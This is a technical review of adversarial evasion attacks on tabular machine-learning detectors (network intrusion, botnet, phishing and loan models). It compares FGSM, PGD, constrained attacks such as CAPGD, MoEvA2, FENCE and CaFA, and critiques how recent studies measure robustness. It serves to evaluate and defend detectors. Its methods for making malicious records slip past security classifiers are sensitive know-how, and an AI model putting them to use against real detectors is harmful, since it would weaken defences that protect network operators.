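The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters the correct answer. *Insights* gives the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, but the applicant is now a greater risk, so a model that switches from approval to rejection is probably right.

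For intrusion records, the risk that the altered record no longer describes an attack is greatest when the attack consists of volume, as in a flood that tries to overwhelm a host with connections. Suppose a flooding record in NSL-KDD shows 500 recent connections to the same host. The column runs to 511, so with min-max scaling a step of ε = 0.1 lowers the count by about 51, to 449, which is still clearly a flood. At ε = 0.3, the count falls to about 347. At ε = 1, the largest budget in TabAttackBench, it can fall to zero. At some count in between, the connections stop straining the host, but that threshold varies by host and the dataset doesn't record it.

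Even a low count doesn't determine the label. The first connection of a flood has no predecessors, so its record may look like an ordinary visitor's even though it belongs to the attack. A low count after an FGSM step could describe either the start of a flood or harmless traffic. The original label was based on knowledge of what the sender was doing, which nobody has for an invented record.

Attacks that depend on content are less sensitive to such changes. A connection in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights is still a break-in if it lasts twice as long, provided that the mask holds the content features fixed.

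Full masking keeps the label valid but can be too strict for volume attacks. If the tester fixes a flood's count at 500, the test excludes a flood of 450 connections, which does nearly the same harm. Setting a minimum count instead would include such cases. Someone who knows the protected service has to choose that minimum, and the choice should appear beside the result, because allowing lower counts will usually make the detector look weaker.

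### From the record back to the traffic

A record that passes the first six checks may still not correspond to any real traffic. Merzouk describes the audit's criteria as necessary but not sufficient, and argues that experiments on data alone can't definitively prove a detector vulnerable, which would take a complete attack on a real network.

FGSM alters the features, so someone would have to find traffic that produces the altered values. No general formula does that, because the software that turns traffic into features discards most of the information. Many different flows can have 12,000 bytes in 20 packets, while some combinations of features cannot come from any flow.

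Pierazzi and colleagues set out this argument in 2020, mainly for malicious software. They distinguished the feature space, which contains the numbers a classifier reads, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A change to a real object has side effects on features the attacker didn't mean to change. For example, sending more data may also raise the number of packets and lengthen the connection, and some of those changes may make the detector more likely to flag the traffic. They also showed that the gap between the two spaces doesn't guarantee safety, by producing altered Android apps that evaded a malware detector.

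Apruzzese and colleagues also object that many studies assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector, or who can send it any number of trial inputs unnoticed. In practice the detector is among the best-protected parts of a network, and an attacker with direct access to it could bypass the defence anyway. Even the organisation using the detector may not know the model's parameters if it bought the detector from another company. The researchers conclude that few papers describe scenarios representative of real defence, and worry that defenders may spend money guarding against unrealistic threats or decide that every machine-learning detector is unreliable.

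A supporter of feature-space tests can reply that the owner isn't trying to imitate an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves call it an important goal to study the effect of attacks on any such system. The owner wants to know how bad things could get, and a test with too much freedom should err on the side of caution. In symbols, let A be the set of all records within the budget, and let V be the records that an attacker's real traffic could produce. If V lies inside A, then

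max over V of J(x') ≤ max over A of J(x')

The highest loss among the realistic records in V can't exceed the highest loss among all the records in A. With two classes, a detector that withstands every record in A therefore withstands every record in V, so the tester doesn't have to work out which records are valid.

The reply is sound if its two conditions hold, but FGSM tests often meet neither. V may not lie inside A, because real changes aren't limited to a fixed budget per feature. In the invented flow, sending 17,000 bytes in 12 packets gives a possible mean of about 1,417 bytes per packet. The byte and packet counts stay within their limits, but the mean moves by more than half its range, so a test with ε = 0.05 excludes that flow.

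The other condition is that the tester finds the maximum loss over A, which FGSM may not find for a deep network. That maximum bounds both the loss FGSM reaches and the worst loss over V, but either of those two could be the higher one. Only a mathematical proof covering every record in A would turn a passed test into a guarantee.

The seven-column detector meets this condition because it is linear, so if the clipped attack fails at ε = 0.1, no valid record within that budget can evade the detector. The clipped attack succeeds at ε = 0.2, but that result alone doesn't show whether the detector has a real weakness or the altered record is impossible, so the seven questions become necessary. The second question is enough for this detector, because the evasion depends on a record that is partly TCP and partly UDP.

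## Attacks that respect the constraints

Discarding impossible records after an attack can leave a tester with no records to evaluate. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, ran ordinary PGD against a neural network that detects botnets, which are groups of infected computers that an intruder controls. PGD fooled the network on all 389 botnet records, but none of the altered records obeyed the rules of the data. To find out whether any valid record could have fooled the network, the tester has to build those rules into the attack.

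### Where the rules come from

Someone who knows the data can write the rules by hand. Simonetto and colleagues provide a small language for this, which covers fixed features, ranges, types and relations between features. One of their data sets, LCLD, contains loan requests, where the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

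The botnet records come from CTU-13, a dataset of traffic captured at a Czech university. Each record has 756 features, 324 of which can't change. The features must also satisfy 360 relations, such as the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet.

Writing 360 rules takes expertise, so other researchers mine rules from real records. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any rule that a record breaks, so a single faulty record can delete a true rule. In their illustration, the surviving rules allow SSH only over TCP and the clock service NTP only over UDP, but allow DNS address lookups over either.

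The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11 and mined 5,330 rules. The cut lowered their model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. Some rules follow from network protocols, such as the rule that a refused connection carries no bytes. Another rule, which no protocol requires, linked certain connection errors to traffic spread across many hosts, a pattern that occurred almost only in probing attacks. This rule describes how the attackers in the 1998 simulation behaved, so a test that enforces it excludes intruders who behave differently.

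*CaFA* instead mines denial constraints, which are rules that certain conditions never hold together when two records are compared. One such rule for network flows is that no flow has at least as many bytes as another, at most as many packets, and a smaller mean packet size. The impossible flow from the previous section, with 17,000 bytes in 10 packets and a stated mean of 675, breaks this rule when compared with a real flow of 16,000 bytes in 12 packets, whose mean is about 1,333. It doesn't break the rule when compared with its own original, whose mean was 600, so whether the test catches it depends on which real records the tester compares it with.

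Constraint mining can produce false rules that reject real records. These rules limit the attack's options, so the detector looks stronger than it is. Mining can also miss true rules, which makes the detector look weaker than it is because the attack can use impossible records.

CaFA uses records of bank clients to estimate how many of its mined rules are false and how many rules are missing. To check for false rules, the researchers measured the share of unaltered test records that satisfy every mined rule. To check for missing ones, they broke one of four known rules in a record and checked whether the record then violated any mined rule.

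| Mined rules | Real records accepted | Deliberate violations caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valiant's algorithm, 51,000 rules | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million denial constraints | 14.4% | 100% |

CaFA uses the set of 5,000 rules, which rejects nearly 12% of real clients. Its mining tool allows each rule a violation rate of up to 1% so that a useful rule isn't eliminated because of one malformed record, but these small error rates add up over thousands of rules. The four known rules are also open to question. One requires students to be single and no older than 35, which holds for 99.8% of the records, but a student can be married and 40.

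Neither miner is a good source of exact formulas, because Sheatsley and colleagues group continuous values into bins before mining, and CaFA compares each feature only with the same feature in another record. Mining is more useful for combinations of categories.

### Penalties

A penalty turns each rule into a score that is 0 when a record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. If a and b are two quantities computed from the record, the scores are

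for a ≤ b: max(0, a − b)

for a = b: |a − b|

When several rules must all hold, their penalties add up. When only one of several has to hold, the smallest penalty counts. The attack then tries to maximise

J'(x) = J(x) − (sum of all penalties)

The impossible flow has a recorded mean of 675 bytes per packet, but its bytes divided by packets equals 1,700. The rule that these two values must match therefore gives a penalty of |675 − 1,700| = 1,025. The limit of 1,500 bytes per packet gives a penalty of 0, since 675 is below it. Correcting the mean to 1,700 removes the first penalty but raises the second to 200.

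These penalties are in bytes, while a cross-entropy loss is usually a single-digit number. If the two were added without scaling, the penalties would far outweigh the loss, and the attack would do little except restore validity. Dividing by the feature's range of 1,500 reduces the 1,025 to about 0.68. The weight on the penalties also affects the result, so a tester should report it.

A penalty does not change FGSM's step. The original record is real, so it satisfies every rule and every penalty is 0. Software normally also gives these penalties a slope of 0 at that point, so the penalized loss J' has the same gradient as the original loss J. A penalty can change the direction only from the second step of an iterative attack onwards, once the record has broken a rule.

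Sign steps also work badly with equality constraints. Suppose a total must equal the sum of two parts, and all three features have the same range. A sign step moves each feature by +α or −α, so the difference between the total and the sum of its parts changes by ±α or ±3α. One sign step from a valid record therefore always breaks the rule, unless a slope is zero or clipping stops a move.

Simonetto and colleagues added penalties to PGD to make constrained PGD (C-PGD). It uses the gradients of the convex penalties (bowl-shaped, without false low points) and repairs the record after each step to satisfy the remaining rules. They compared it with ordinary PGD, PGD followed by a solver that looks for a valid record near the altered one, and MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm. In the table, "valid" means the record obeys the rules and stays within the budget.

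| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: fooled | Loans: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: fooled | Botnet: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

C-PGD found a valid evasion for about one loan request in ten and for no botnet record. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the botnet failure to the 360 relations, whose penalty gradients point in different and sometimes opposite directions. The solver found a valid version of every altered botnet record, but the network classified all of them correctly.

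MoEvA2 uses the same penalties without gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record, which is valid, then mixes and mutates them. It keeps the versions that do best on three goals: a low probability for the attack class, a small distance from the original, and a small total penalty. Its near-perfect scores show that the penalties measured validity well enough and that there were plenty of valid evasions, which C-PGD's gradient steps did not find.

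The loan results are also evidence against treating ordinary PGD's success rate as a cautious upper estimate. PGD fooled the network on 22.20% of requests with no constraints, while MoEvA2 fooled it on 97.48% with every constraint enforced. A tester who relied on PGD and ignored validity would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

### Repair

Repair recomputes the dependent features after each attack step. For a network flow, the attack would change the byte and packet counts, then set the mean packet size to bytes divided by packets. It would then compute the next gradient on a record whose mean is correct.

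Simonetto added this to a stronger version of C-PGD in 2024, called Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), which keeps the penalties and works as follows.

1. Start one run from the original record and another from a random point within the budget.
2. Step along the gradient of J', with a first step size of 2ε, and project the result back into the budget.
3. Blend the new move with the previous one, so that the attack keeps some momentum.
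4. Wherever a rule has the form "feature = formula", set the feature to the value of the formula.
5. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised J', or if the best value so far hasn't improved since the last checkpoint.

The published update uses the gradient itself rather than its sign because the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, here to 0.5. Repair follows projection, so it can push a record back over the budget, as recomputing the mean did in the flow. A final check counts such a record as a failure.

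CAPGD was tested on five neural network designs and four data sets: phishing addresses (URL), the loan requests, the botnet traffic and intensive-care patients (WiDS). The table gives robust accuracy, which is the share of records from the critical class (such as botnet traffic) that a network still classifies correctly after the attack. An invalid record counts as correctly classified. Each range covers the five networks.

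| Data | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAPGD, then MoEvA2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| URL | 92.5–94.4% | 88.5–93.3% | 10.9–72.6% | 17.5–58.2% | 8.9–58.0% |
| LCLD | 66.4–69.5% | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% | 0.8–55.4% | 0.0–53.6% |
| CTU-13 | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% | 0.0–95.3% |
| WiDS | 72.3–79.7% | 71.5–77.5% | 10.2–65.1% | 13.9–68.8% | 5.3–63.8% |

Repair explains only part of the improvement over C-PGD. When Simonetto switched off the repair after each step, CAPGD got weaker only on the loan data, where robust accuracy on one network rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. The repair step handles only equalities, and the URL rules are inequalities and if-then conditions, such as a host name being no longer than the whole address. On URL and WiDS, replacing the adaptive step size weakened the attack much more, and robust accuracy on one WiDS network rose from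 10.2% to 42.3%.

C-PGD's fixed step-size schedule may also have unfairly handicapped it in this comparison. With the ten iterations used here, the first step size is ε/10, the second is ε/100, and so on. If each step is as long as its step size, the whole path covers about 11% of the budget. In that case, C-PGD's tiny effect is weak evidence against penalties, which CAPGD also uses.

On the botnet data, CAPGD found no valid evasion for any of the five networks. Simonetto's hybrid, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD fails. Across all the data, MoEvA2 succeeded on 953 records where the other attacks in the comparison failed, and CAPGD on 477, so neither could replace the other. CAA was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone because CAPGD handled the easy records in seconds. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes an earlier version that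 also ran C-PGD, in which the genetic search still supplied 65.5% of the valid evasions.

CAA brought one botnet network from 96.1% to zero and another from 95.1% to 40.8%. It barely affected the other three, but when Simonetto ran the genetic search for 1,000 generations instead of 100, one of them fell to zero, as did the network at 40.8%. A tester who sees no effect should therefore lengthen the search before concluding that a network is robust.

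The budget also limits which features an attack can change. If yes-or-no and one-hot columns run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean budget of 0.5 rules out every yes-or-no change and category switch, so the test covers only numerical changes. With a budget of 5, robust accuracy on one URL network fell from 49.5% to 0.4%. The larger budget also allows bigger numerical changes, so the fall isn't evidence about categories in particular.

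### Repairing whole families of features

The botnet features used in these tests come from *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019). The FENCE attack sorts dependent features into families, such as all the packet, byte and duration statistics for one network port. At each iteration it picks the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, FENCE changes one representative feature, such as the number of packets, and recomputes the rest with rules written for that family. It halves the change until the record fits the budget.

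These rules can do more than CAPGD's repair. They keep each minimum below its average and each maximum above it, hold the ratio of bytes to packets within limits, and only allow traffic to increase. FENCE evaded a botnet detector on 99% of the records at a Euclidean distance of 16. CAPGD failed completely on the same features, but its budget was 0.5 and it was tested on different networks, so the comparison doesn't establish that families are the better method.

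Chernikova and Oprea's second data set gives a cleaner comparison. It uses 89 features to describe web domains that computers in a large company contacted, and an attacker could change 31 of those features. They attacked 412 malicious domains that their classifier had detected, allowing each altered example to be up to a distance of 20 from the original.

| Attack | Success |
| --- | --- |
| FENCE, lowering the malicious score within the budget | 98.3% |
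| FENCE, trading distance against misclassification | 79% |
| FENCE's repairs, features picked at random | 91.7% |
| the same, with random amounts too | 57% |
| C&W, then a single repair at the end | 2 of 412 |

C&W without any repair succeeded about 98% of the time, but its records were inconsistent. In one, a single computer had made 233.56 connections to the domain, yet the average per computer was 59.94. When such records were repaired only at the end, almost all of them stopped evading the classifier. Repairing them during the attack gave a 91.7% success rate even with randomly chosen features, so on this data, keeping the record consistent throughout mattered far more than choosing the best feature. The loan data showed the same effect, but less strongly.

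FENCE guarantees that a record obeys the specified rules, which may not include every rule that matters. The corrected version of the inconsistent record still had a fractional number of connections, 233.56. In one of FENCE's evasions, the age of the domain's registration rose from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this burden and suggest holding that feature constant where the burden is prohibitive.

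### Projection

Projection takes an altered record that breaks the rules and searches for a nearby record that satisfies them all. Unlike repair, it doesn't need a formula for each dependent feature, so it also works with mined rules. However, it can undo the evasion, because the solver enforces the rules without taking the classifier into account. In the earlier botnet test, the solver restored validity but lost every evasion.

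CaFA is designed to minimize the work left for the solver. Its gradient attack, TabPGD, takes sign steps that are a fixed fraction of each feature's range and enforces types and ranges as it goes. For categorical features, it adds up the gradients over all iterations and picks the category with the largest total, so rounding after each small step can't block a change of category.

Whole-number features could still get stuck at their random starting values. In CaFA's tests, each step was 1/3,000 of a feature's range, so rounding to the nearest whole number would undo the step for any feature with a range below 1,500. A tester who uses these settings should check that whole-number features change between iterations.

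CaFA can optionally run TabPGD repeatedly. After each run, it scores every feature by its gradient times its change, divided by its range, and freezes the one with the lowest score. This can halve the number of changed features. The solver then receives the rules and the altered record, and may change only some of the features. CaFA searches for the smallest number of free features that allows a solution, up to half of all features. A "nearby" record is therefore mainly one with few changed features, rather than one a short distance away.

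*CaFA* produced valid evasions more often than PGD, C-PGD and MoEvA2 on phishing pages, bank clients and the Adult census records, for both types of network in the study. Successful attacks changed 15% to 30% of a record's features on average. But a record counts as valid if it satisfies the mined rules, which the solver also enforces, so the score can't measure how good those rules are.

In a small case study, researchers altered the feature records of 11 real phishing pages and tried to build web pages that matched. They succeeded for at most six of the 11. Projecting onto the denial constraints did no better than changing as few features as possible. The mined constraints had missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links, so a projected record could still be impossible. Eleven pages are too few to rank the methods, but the result suggests that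 a tester without good constraints should start by keeping the number of changed features low.

### Do constraints protect a model?

Sheatsley and colleagues argue that rules that block so many altered records are a defence in themselves. They attacked networks trained on NSL-KDD and on phishing pages, and found that up to 82% of the records altered by PGD broke the mined rules. They then used a solver that could change up to 20% of the features to make the invalid records satisfy the rules. On the phishing data, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

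Their choice of rules favoured the attacker. They mined the most permissive set that Valiant's algorithm can produce, because stricter settings accept only the training records. They also kept each feature within the range observed for its own class, so an altered flood still had a packet rate seen in real floods.

The scoring favoured the defender, though, because it counted a record that still broke the rules after projection as correctly classified. About 40% of PGD's phishing records couldn't be projected, which alone could account for the whole 34%. With 10 features, the 20% allowance let the solver change only two, while PGD typically changes nearly all of them. So the gain may reflect the solver's small allowance more than any property of the phishing detector.

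Sheatsley and colleagues' alternative to PGD, which changes only the most influential feature at each step, supports this reading. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could project almost all of them.

CaFA later repeated the phishing test with rules mined the same way. The attacks in the table below differ in how they alter and project a record. The last column gives the share of records that were both valid and misclassified.

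| Attack on phishing records | Who ran it | Valid evasions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, following Sheatsley and colleagues | CaFA | 32.4% |
| PGD | Sheatsley and colleagues | 60.0% |
| one feature at a time | Sheatsley and colleagues | 60.0% |
| PGD with tuning | CaFA | 67.1% |
| TabPGD with projection | CaFA | 87.6% |

The rate ranges from 32.4% to 87.6% under the same kind of rules. Even the two versions of Sheatsley and colleagues' PGD differ by almost 28 points, perhaps because CaFA used its own implementation, as no public code was available. The lower rates are therefore due at least as much to the attack as to the protection from the rules.

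To measure how much constraints protect a classifier, we can compare the success rates of the best attack that obeys them and the best attack that ignores them. In the 2021 botnet test, these rates were the same. PGD fooled the network on every record when it ignored the constraints, and MoEvA2 did so while satisfying all 360. Results could differ for other networks or smaller attack budgets, but the number of constraints clearly doesn't show how much protection they provide.

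Simonetto and colleagues tried to defend the network by adding constraints. They paired important features and gave the network an extra yes-or-no input for each pair, equal to 1 if exactly one of the two features is at or above its average. An altered record had to keep these extra inputs consistent with the original features. The MoEvA2 attack's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan data and from 100% to 0% on the botnet data.

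A real attacker wouldn't face this obstacle, because the detector's own software would compute the extra inputs from whatever traffic arrived, so they would always be consistent. Only an attack on the feature records has to make them consistent itself, and MoEvA2 had to do this by trial and error. Each extra input that flips between 0 and 1 also counts toward the distance limit, although the flip requires no effort from the attacker. The retrained network may still have become harder to fool, but the test attack was also handicapped, and these figures don't separate the two effects. Rerunning the attack with the extra inputs recomputed after every change and excluded from the distance would show how much of the protection remains.

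## Measuring the damage and reading the numbers

The same attack test can show a drop of 8 points or 38, depending on what the tester counts. Suppose a test set contains 2,000 attack records and 8,000 normal ones, and the tester alters only the attacks. A complete report on that test might look like the following example, which uses invented numbers.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Scaler | min-max, fitted to the training records, with the divisor s listed for every feature |
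| Features changed | 30 numerical features, the rest masked |
| Clipping and types | clipped to each feature's range, counts rounded |
| Attacks | FGSM; PGD with 40 steps of ε/4; random search |
| Budgets | ε = 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Attacks detected at ε = 0 | 1,900 of 2,000 |
| Attacks detected after FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 1,140 of 2,000 |
| New misses that are valid records | 190 of 760 |
| False alarms | 80 of 8,000 normal records |
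| Attacks detected after random noise, ε = 0.1 | 1,882 of 2,000 |
| Repeats | five networks trained from different random seeds; FGSM success from 31% to 47% |

FGSM lowers overall accuracy by only 7.6 points, from 98.2% to 90.6%, because it leaves the normal records unchanged. The detection rate falls by 38 points, from 95% to 57%. Of the 1,900 attacks the detector originally caught, it now misses 760, an attack success rate of 40%. If only valid records count as evasions, the rate is 190 out of 1,900, or 10%. All of these figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the denominator to interpret any of them.

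Random noise of the same size as the FGSM step makes the detector miss only 18 more attacks, so nearly all the damage comes from the step's direction. If noise had done as much damage as FGSM, the detector would have a more basic problem, because ordinary variation in traffic could also make it miss attacks.

### Accuracy and the detection rate

In elShehaby and Matrawy's study of network depth, the network with five hidden layers still had an accuracy of 80.0% after FGSM at ε = 0.1, but its detection rate was zero. About a fifth of the test records were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also score about 80%. The network with one hidden layer had an accuracy of 93.9% and a detection rate of 70.0%, so the two networks differed by 14 points in accuracy and 70 points in detection rate.

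The rarer attacks are, the less accuracy drops when a detector misses them. In elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 study, about 6% of the test records were attacks, judging from the clean scores, so a detector that never flagged anything would be about 94% accurate. One of the study's networks, with a single hidden layer and 12 features, was 99.5% accurate before any records were altered, yet it missed more than 5% of the attacks.

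Studies should also report the share of normal records that trigger a false alarm, because that rate doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Many report precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, which falls as attacks become rarer. The one-layer network in the depth study had a clean precision of 99.4%, or about 12 false alarms for every 8,000 normal records. On a network where one connection in 1,000 is an attack, the same false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 40%.

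Precision in that study rose slightly under FGSM, to 99.6% at ε = 0.1, even though the classifier caught 30% fewer attacks, so false alarms must have roughly halved. FGSM with true labels should push normal records towards "attack" and cause more false alarms, but here it seems to have pushed them further into "normal". Testers can avoid this ambiguity by altering only attack records.

A column headed "recall" isn't always the detection rate, although the two words often mean the same thing. Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, in *Penetrating the Power Grid*, tested three classifiers on records from a model electricity network, and their clean recall equals accuracy to four decimal places for every classifier. Raj and colleagues also list identical accuracy and recall in every row. This happens when software computes recall for each class and averages the results, weighted by class size. With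 N records in total, n_c in class c and t_c of those labelled correctly,

Σ (n_c/N) · (t_c/n_c) = Σ t_c / N = accuracy

A weighted recall therefore adds nothing to the accuracy, and it can stay high while the detector misses every attack.

Mutua and colleagues also mixed the altered attack records with unaltered normal ones before scoring. At ε = 0.45, the accuracy of XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, fell from 94.64% to 72.03%. Half of the test records were normal and didn't change, so the 22.6-point drop came entirely from the attack records, where accuracy fell by about 45 points.

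### Results from 2025 and 2026

Four recent studies ran FGSM on z-scored intrusion records. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, averaged accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, while the other three studies reported results at single budgets.

| Study | Data | Model | Scaler | ε | Clean | Attacked | Validity checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raj and colleagues, 2026 | ACI-IoT-2023 | "CNN" | z-score | 0.01 | accuracy 99.1% | 95.5% | no |
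| | | "CNN" | z-score | 0.1 | accuracy 99.1% | 49.5% | no |
| | | random forest, by transfer | z-score | 0.01 | accuracy 99.98% | 26.8% | no |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, 2025 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | one hidden layer | z-score | 0.1 | detection 100% | 70.0% | no |
| | | five hidden layers | z-score | 0.1 | detection 99.9% | 0% | no |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, corrected | one hidden layer, 30 features | z-score | 0.5 | detection 99.9% | average attack success below 30% | no |
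| Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026 | UNSW-NB15 | two hidden layers | z-score | 0 to 0.30 | accuracy 77.4% | 69.2% on average | no |

The models can't be ranked from these rows, even though the scaler is the same. Raj and colleagues' accuracy covers 12 classes, so it also falls when a network misclassifies one kind of attack as another. Their "CNN" (convolutional neural network) has six fully connected layers and no convolutions. The 2026 success rate is an average over several attack methods. None of the studies established how many of the altered records could exist.

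The random forest had the most striking result, losing 73 points of accuracy at the smallest budget. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to the sharp thresholds in decision trees, which a tiny change can cross. But accuracy then barely changed as ε grew tenfold, and it was between 26.6% and 26.9% in five of their six attack settings.

Normal traffic made up 66,299 of the 246,283 test records, or 26.9%. A forest that called every record normal would be 26.9% accurate, and its weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 0.114. The reported F1 scores in those five settings run from 0.112 to 0.118, so the forest probably labelled nearly everything normal, which would put its detection rate near zero. However, Raj and colleagues write that it also failed to recognise normal traffic, which is inconsistent with this explanation. A table of true against predicted classes would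 show which account is correct.

Even if the forest did collapse in this way, the gradient may not be the reason. The forest also reads each flow's timestamp and identifier. Laboratory attacks often run in scheduled blocks, so a forest can learn when they happened. Shifting the timestamp by 0.01 standard deviations in either direction might then move a record out of its block. Raj and colleagues added random noise at the same three sizes and concluded that the CNN coped best, but they give no figures for the forest. If noise of 0.01 also brought the forest down to 27%, the result would reflect fragile features rather than FGSM. Another check would be to mask the timestamp and identifier columns and repeat the test.

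They also report a score called CLEVER. The name normally refers to an estimate of the smallest change that makes a given model err, but their formula is the average distance between 100 records of the same class. It doesn't involve a classifier, so the score would be the same for every architecture and can't support their conclusion that certain attacks are vulnerable "across all architectures".

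The 2026 study by elShehaby and Matrawy has a similar problem with "confidence drop", which they define as the fall in the probability given to the correct class. They report a high success rate but a minimal confidence drop for their deepest networks. But when a confident network changes its answer, the probability of the correct class has to fall from nearly 1 to below a half. The two findings are easier to reconcile if they actually measured the probability of whichever class the network predicted.

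### A budget without meaning

An ε value can mean little unless it is converted back into raw units, as *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (2021) shows. In it, Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on Bot-IoT, a set of traffic from simulated connected devices. They scaled ten features to between −1 and 1 and tried ε values from 0 to 1. Untargeted FGSM lowered every score starting at ε = 0.2, but the targeted version barely affected accuracy until ε = 0.8.

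On that scale, a step of 0.8 is 40% of a feature's range. The ten features include the minimum, mean and maximum duration of a group of records. A step of this size that raises the minimum and lowers the maximum can easily leave the minimum above the maximum.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tried larger values of ε than the 0.02 used in an earlier NSL-KDD study because Bot-IoT has more records, but the number of records doesn't affect how far a step moves each one. They also concluded that networks trained on Bot-IoT are more robust than those trained on NSL-KDD. The ε values from the two studies support that conclusion only if they represent comparable changes.

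The gap between the two versions of the attack is suspicious as well. With two classes, lowering the loss on "normal" and raising the loss on "attack" move an attack record in the same direction, so both versions should do about the same damage. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the targeted version as making the data look more like the label column. If they used each record's true label as the target, FGSM would have pushed the records towards their correct class, and accuracy would not drop until the steps were large enough to overshoot.

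The test set contained only 107 normal records out of 733,705, so accuracy and recall (the detection rate) can't differ by more than 0.015 percentage points. But the published recall began to fall at ε = 0.5 and the published accuracy only at ε = 0.8, so at least one of them must measure something else.

### The robustness index

Rajhans and Khawarey condense a whole curve of accuracies into one number, the robustness index:

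RI = (1/ε_max) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, taken from 0 to ε_max

Acc(ε) is the accuracy after an attack with budget ε. The index is the average of Acc(ε), estimated here from ten budgets between 0 and 0.30. A value of 1 means the classifier made no mistakes at any budget.

An average is less sensitive to the choice of a single ε, but it discards the shape of the curve. The index is 0.6 if accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 20% over the range, and also if accuracy stays at 100% until ε = 0.15 and then drops at once to 20%. Only the second detector keeps its full accuracy under small changes. The index also depends on ε_max, so two studies can be compared only if they use the same range in the same units.

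A detector that labels every record "attack" is useless, but its index is 0.5 on balanced data because it is right half the time, however the records are changed. Several of the tree models below score lower under a strong attack. Averaging the detection rate instead of accuracy, and reporting false alarms next to it, would make the index more useful for intrusion detection.

### Why PGD looked weaker than FGSM

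Rajhans and Khawarey found that FGSM did more damage than PGD, although PGD should be the stronger attack. To find out why, they reran PGD with ten steps and five step sizes α. The table gives the results on UNSW-NB15 and the farthest ten steps can move a feature before projection. A lower index means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Farthest move in ten steps | Robustness index |
| --- | --- | --- |
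| FGSM | ε in one step | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

With the default step size of α = 0.01, PGD can't move any feature by more than 0.10, so at every larger budget it falls short of the limit, while FGSM uses the full budget. PGD beats FGSM only at the last two step sizes, which are also the only ones large enough to cover the full 0.30.

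PGD falls short of the edge of the ε-box at large budgets, because ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10. Rajhans and Khawarey explain the result differently. They treat those ten steps as enough to cover ε = 0.30, and they think projection keeps PGD from reaching the edge at small budgets. But at ε = 0.033, a feature whose slope keeps its sign moves to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The fourth step would take it to 0.04, and projection brings it back to 0.033, where FGSM also puts it.

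A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that accuracy falls linearly with the distance each feature moves, and that PGD can move a feature no farther than T, the figure in the second column. The average move over budgets from 0 to 0.30 is then T − T²/0.6 when T is below 0.30, compared with 0.15 for FGSM. A line fitted to the FGSM result and the PGD result with the smallest step predicts an index of 0.753 for α = 0.01 and 0.723 for α = 0.02. The reported values are 0.761 and 0.724, so PGD's shorter distance accounts for nearly all of its apparent weakness. When PGD can move far enough, recomputing the gradient gives it an advantage of three to four points over FGSM.

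The study calls the effect specific to z-scored tables, but it doesn't depend on the scaler. Ten steps of 0.01 total at most 0.10, which would fall just as short of 0.30 on pixels. The study's recommended step, ε divided by the number of steps, is better, but it may have held PGD back in TabAttackBench because it limits a feature's total movement to ε. Ten steps of ε/5 can move a feature from one edge of the ε-box to the other, so PGD can recover from early steps in the wrong direction or a bad random start.

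The fitted line gives a clean accuracy of about 80%, while the study's main results list 77.4%. The two sets of figures come from different samples. Rajhans and Khawarey state that the main results use 300 records and the step-size test uses the full test set, but elsewhere they say both gradient attacks ran on the full set. Their random forest reached 96.4% on the same data, so the network was a poor detector even before any attack.

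### Trees have steps, not slopes

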